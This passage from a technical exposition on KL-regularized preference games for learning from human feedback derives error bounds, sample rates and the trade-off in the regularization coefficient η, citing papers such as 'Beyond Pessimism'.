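3. On the right, P̂(y ≻ π̂) equals P̂(y ≻ π*) plus the effect of changing the opponent from π* to π̂. That effect contributes η times the sum of d(y)d(y')P̂(y ≻ y') over all pairs. By skew symmetry, the two orders of each pair have win rates that add up to 1, so this sum is half the square of the total change, which is zero.
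4. What remains on the right is at most ηED. Therefore D² ≤ ηED, and D ≤ ηE.

Because of the cancellation in line 3, the bound depends only on P̂'s errors in comparisons that involve π*. P̂ doesn't have to be accurate on comparisons between two responses that π* rarely plays.

The ordinary minimax winner lacks this stability. In the earlier near tie, b truly beats a 45.1% of the time but the model predicts 50.1%, so the ordinary winner switches from always playing a to always playing b. With η = 1 and a reference policy that plays a and b equally often, the regularized winner's probability of playing b rises only from 48.8% to 50.0%.

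### Why the error is squared

Let Δ(y) be the amount by which P̂ underestimates y's win rate against π̂. Substituting the exponential form into the definition of the regularized shortfall gives an exact formula:

regularized shortfall = (1/η) log E[exp(ηΔ(y))], with y drawn from π̂.

By skew symmetry, Δ averages zero under π̂, so an opponent can gain from the model's errors only by moving away from π̂. The penalty for moving away makes the net gain at most proportional to the squared error, as in the earlier argument from Lee and colleagues. The ordinary game has no such penalty, so the opponent plays the response with the largest Δ.

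If every Δ(y) is between −e and e, the regularized shortfall is at most ηe²/2, by Hoeffding's lemma. It is also at most e, since no opponent can gain more than the largest underestimate. The squared bound is smaller only if e is below 2/η, which is 0.2 for η = 10 and 0.005 for η = 400. Lee and colleagues likewise bound the shortfall by the smaller of a squared and a roughly linear term.

The error e concerns comparisons with π̂, which depends on the fitted model. *Beyond Pessimism* uses the stability lemma to replace it with E, which concerns comparisons with π*, and obtains

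regularized shortfall ≤ (2η + 10η³)E².

The paper states the result for the duality gap, but its derivation covers only one side of the gap. In a preference game that side is the shortfall, so the bound on the full gap is twice the stated bound.

The constant is 12 for η = 1 and 10,020 for η = 10. With E = 0.01, the bound is 0.0012 for η = 1 and 1.002 for η = 10. The second bound is useless because the regularized shortfall cannot exceed 1.

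The paper's proof covers more general games, so the constant can be improved for preferences. Moving from π* to π̂ changes the error against any response by at most D, so e ≤ E + D ≤ (1 + η)E. Substituting this into ηe²/2 gives a constant of η(1 + η)²/2, which is 2 for η = 1 and 605 for η = 10. The constant still grows with the cube of η.

### The 1/n rate

The algorithm in *Beyond Pessimism* fits P̂ by least squares and computes its regularized winner, without any allowance for uncertainty. The mean squared error of the fit falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of labels. Because the bound contains E² and not E, the duality gap falls at the same rate. It is at most of order

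(η + η³) × K × log(N/δ) / n,

where N is the number of candidate models and K measures unilateral coverage, here of the regularized winner π*. Halving the guaranteed gap takes twice as many labels. It takes four times as many under the 1/√n rate for pessimism.

The constants matter as much as the rate. Suppose the reference policy produces each of 100 responses equally often and also supplies the data. E² is then at most 50C(π*) times the mean squared error. With a million candidates, 95% confidence and the earlier maximum-likelihood figure for the error, guaranteeing a regularized shortfall of 0.05 with the paper's constant takes about 510,000 labels at η = 1 and about 34 billion at η = 10. Estimating every pair separately takes 12 million labels and guarantees the same shortfall at every η and in the ordinary game.

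If the data come from ref, the bound doesn't have to depend on rare responses at all. Wu and colleagues prove a 1/n rate for a fixed dataset that covers a single policy, also using the fitted model as it is. Their result is possible because the strongest opponent in the regularized game has the same exponential form as π̂, so it too makes every response at most e^η times as likely as ref does. The exact formula for the shortfall gives a simple version:

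regularized shortfall ≤ e^(2η) × (e^η − 1 − η)/η × ε²,

where ε is the root mean squared error on pairs from ref. For η = 1 this is 5.3ε², whether there are 100 responses or 10³⁷, and about 3,600 labels are enough for a shortfall of 0.05. For η = 10 the constant is about 10¹².

This doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility results, which concern the ordinary win rate. If the reference policy never produces d, the unseen response in those examples, an opponent that plays d incurs an infinite penalty, so the regularized guarantee doesn't protect against that opponent.

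Solving the game by self-play also introduces error. In *Beyond Pessimism*, this error adds at most 24η/√(T + 1) to the duality gap after T rounds. For η = 1, the bound falls below 0.01 after about 5.8 million rounds, though the final policy can be used without averaging over rounds.

### More players, more steps and the wrong model class

The squared error doesn't require a zero-sum game. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* proves a 1/n rate for Nash equilibria in m-player general-sum games. Each player's policy is a best reply to the others' in the estimated game, so the errors cancel to first order as long as the players randomize independently. If they coordinate, the errors don't cancel and the rate returns to 1/√n.

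The proof bounds each player's possible gain from deviating. This bound is η/2 times a squared error at the learned equilibrium, which the proof then converts to an error at the reference policy using the density-ratio bound. With two players, this replaces the cubic constant with (η/2)e^η, which is 1.4 for η = 1 and 110,000 for η = 10. In return, the data only have to cover every response paired with the reference policy. A developer can arrange that in advance because the reference policy is known.

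The extension to games with several steps is much weaker than it looks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, prove a 1/n rate for games of H steps, on the condition that

η + log(1/α) ≤ 1/(4H²),

where α is the smallest positive probability that the reference policy gives any action. (This is a rearrangement of their condition.) If the reference policy ever randomizes between two actions, α is at most 1/2 and log(1/α) is at least 0.69, but the right side is at most 0.25. The theorem therefore applies only when the reference policy is deterministic, and then the penalty leaves the players no choice of action.

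When the model class excludes P*, some error remains no matter how many labels are collected, and this error also enters the bound squared. Hong and colleagues prove this for online learning with a scalar reward. If the best model in the class has a maximum error of ζ, their bound on the total loss over T rounds contains an extra term proportional to ηζ²T, or ηζ² per round. They leave preference feedback for future work, but the exact formula above gives a similar term for preference games. If P̂ is within ζ of P* on every pair, the regularized shortfall is at most ηζ²/2.

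This term can be small even when the policy is bad. In the earlier cycle where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts three ties, so ζ is 0.4 and π̂ is the reference policy. If the reference policy plays a 98% of the time and the other two 1% each, the regularized shortfall for η = 1 is only 0.0015, even though the policy loses to c 89% of the time.

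### Converting back to win rates

If the regularized shortfall is at most s, the definition of J gives, for every opponent π',

P*(π̂ ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 − s + [KL(π̂ ‖ ref) − KL(π' ‖ ref)]/η.

The guarantee is good against opponents that stay close to ref. An opponent that draws five responses from ref and returns one of them, chosen by any rule, has a KL divergence from ref of at most log 5, or about 1.6. With η = 20 and a negligible s, π̂ wins against it at least 42% of the time.

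An opponent that always gives the response y has a KL divergence of log(1/ref(y)) from ref. If ref(y) is e^(−50) and 1/η is 0.05, the formula subtracts 2.5 from the win rate, so it guarantees nothing. The term KL(π̂ ‖ ref)/η adds at most 0.5, because otherwise π̂ would do better against itself by switching to ref. A typical 200-token answer has a probability of roughly e^(−50) under a language model with the branching factor of 1.28 mentioned earlier.

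Keeping the policy close to ref can cause a real loss even when the preference model is perfect. Suppose y has probability e^(−50) under ref and always beats every other response, while the others tie with one another. The minimax winner always plays y. With η = 20, the regularized winner π* plays y with probability e^(−40), so it loses to y essentially every time and its ordinary shortfall is almost exactly 0.5. More labels don't remove this shortfall, because they only bring π̂ closer to π*. π* plays y at least half the time only if η is 100 or more.

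In the near tie with η = 1, the regularized shortfall of π̂ is only 0.0003, but its ordinary shortfall is 0.0245. Even the regularized winner of the true preferences has an ordinary shortfall of 0.0239, so nearly all of the loss comes from the penalty and very little from the model's error. (The ordinary winner of P̂ does worse still, with a shortfall of 0.049, because the even reference policy happens to be a good hedge here.)

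### The trade-off in η

A larger η reduces how much the penalties subtract from the guaranteed win rate but worsens the error bounds. The table assumes E = 0.001 and an opponent that always gives a response that ref produces once in 1,000 samples.

| η | Largest ratio to ref | (2η + 10η³)E² | Subtracted for the opponent's KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.00001 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
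| 100 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 10 | 0.07 |

None of these three settings guarantees a positive win rate if we leave out the term for π̂'s own divergence. The best choice is η ≈ 22, which guarantees about 8%. If the error is known to be at most 0.001 on every pair, the tighter bound ηe²/2 gives a guarantee of 43% at η = 100. But in that case the ordinary winner of P̂ guarantees 49.9% with no penalty.

Tuning η for the ordinary win rate also removes the fast rate. For an opponent with a KL divergence of k, the total loss under the tighter bound is ηe²/2 + k/η. The best η is √(2k)/e, which makes the loss e√(2k), again proportional to the error. If e falls as 1/√n, so does this loss, while the lowest total loss under the bound with the cubic constant falls only as 1/n^(1/4).

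The same limit holds when there is one agent and no opponent. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, studies an agent that can sample any action in any state. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed for a regularized loss of ε is proportional to

1 / (ε × max(ε, β)),

where β is the KL coefficient. The fast rate therefore begins only when ε is below β. Liu proves that no algorithm can do better in the relevant range, even if it chooses where to sample. An agent that uses the penalty only to approximate the unregularized optimum to within ε needs a β smaller than ε, which brings back the 1/ε² rate.

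At the other extreme, Liu shows that a very strong penalty makes the reference policy nearly optimal without any labelled comparisons. In a preference game, the exact formula limits the reference policy's regularized shortfall to η/8. For η = 0.1 this limit is 0.0125, but it gives very little information about what people prefer.

Published training runs often use much larger values of η than those at which these theorems are informative. Nan and colleagues used an η of at least 400 in their experiments. At η = 400, a response with a reference probability of e^(−50) lowers the guaranteed win rate by only 0.125, but the bound from *Beyond Pessimism* is informative only if E is below about 0.00004.
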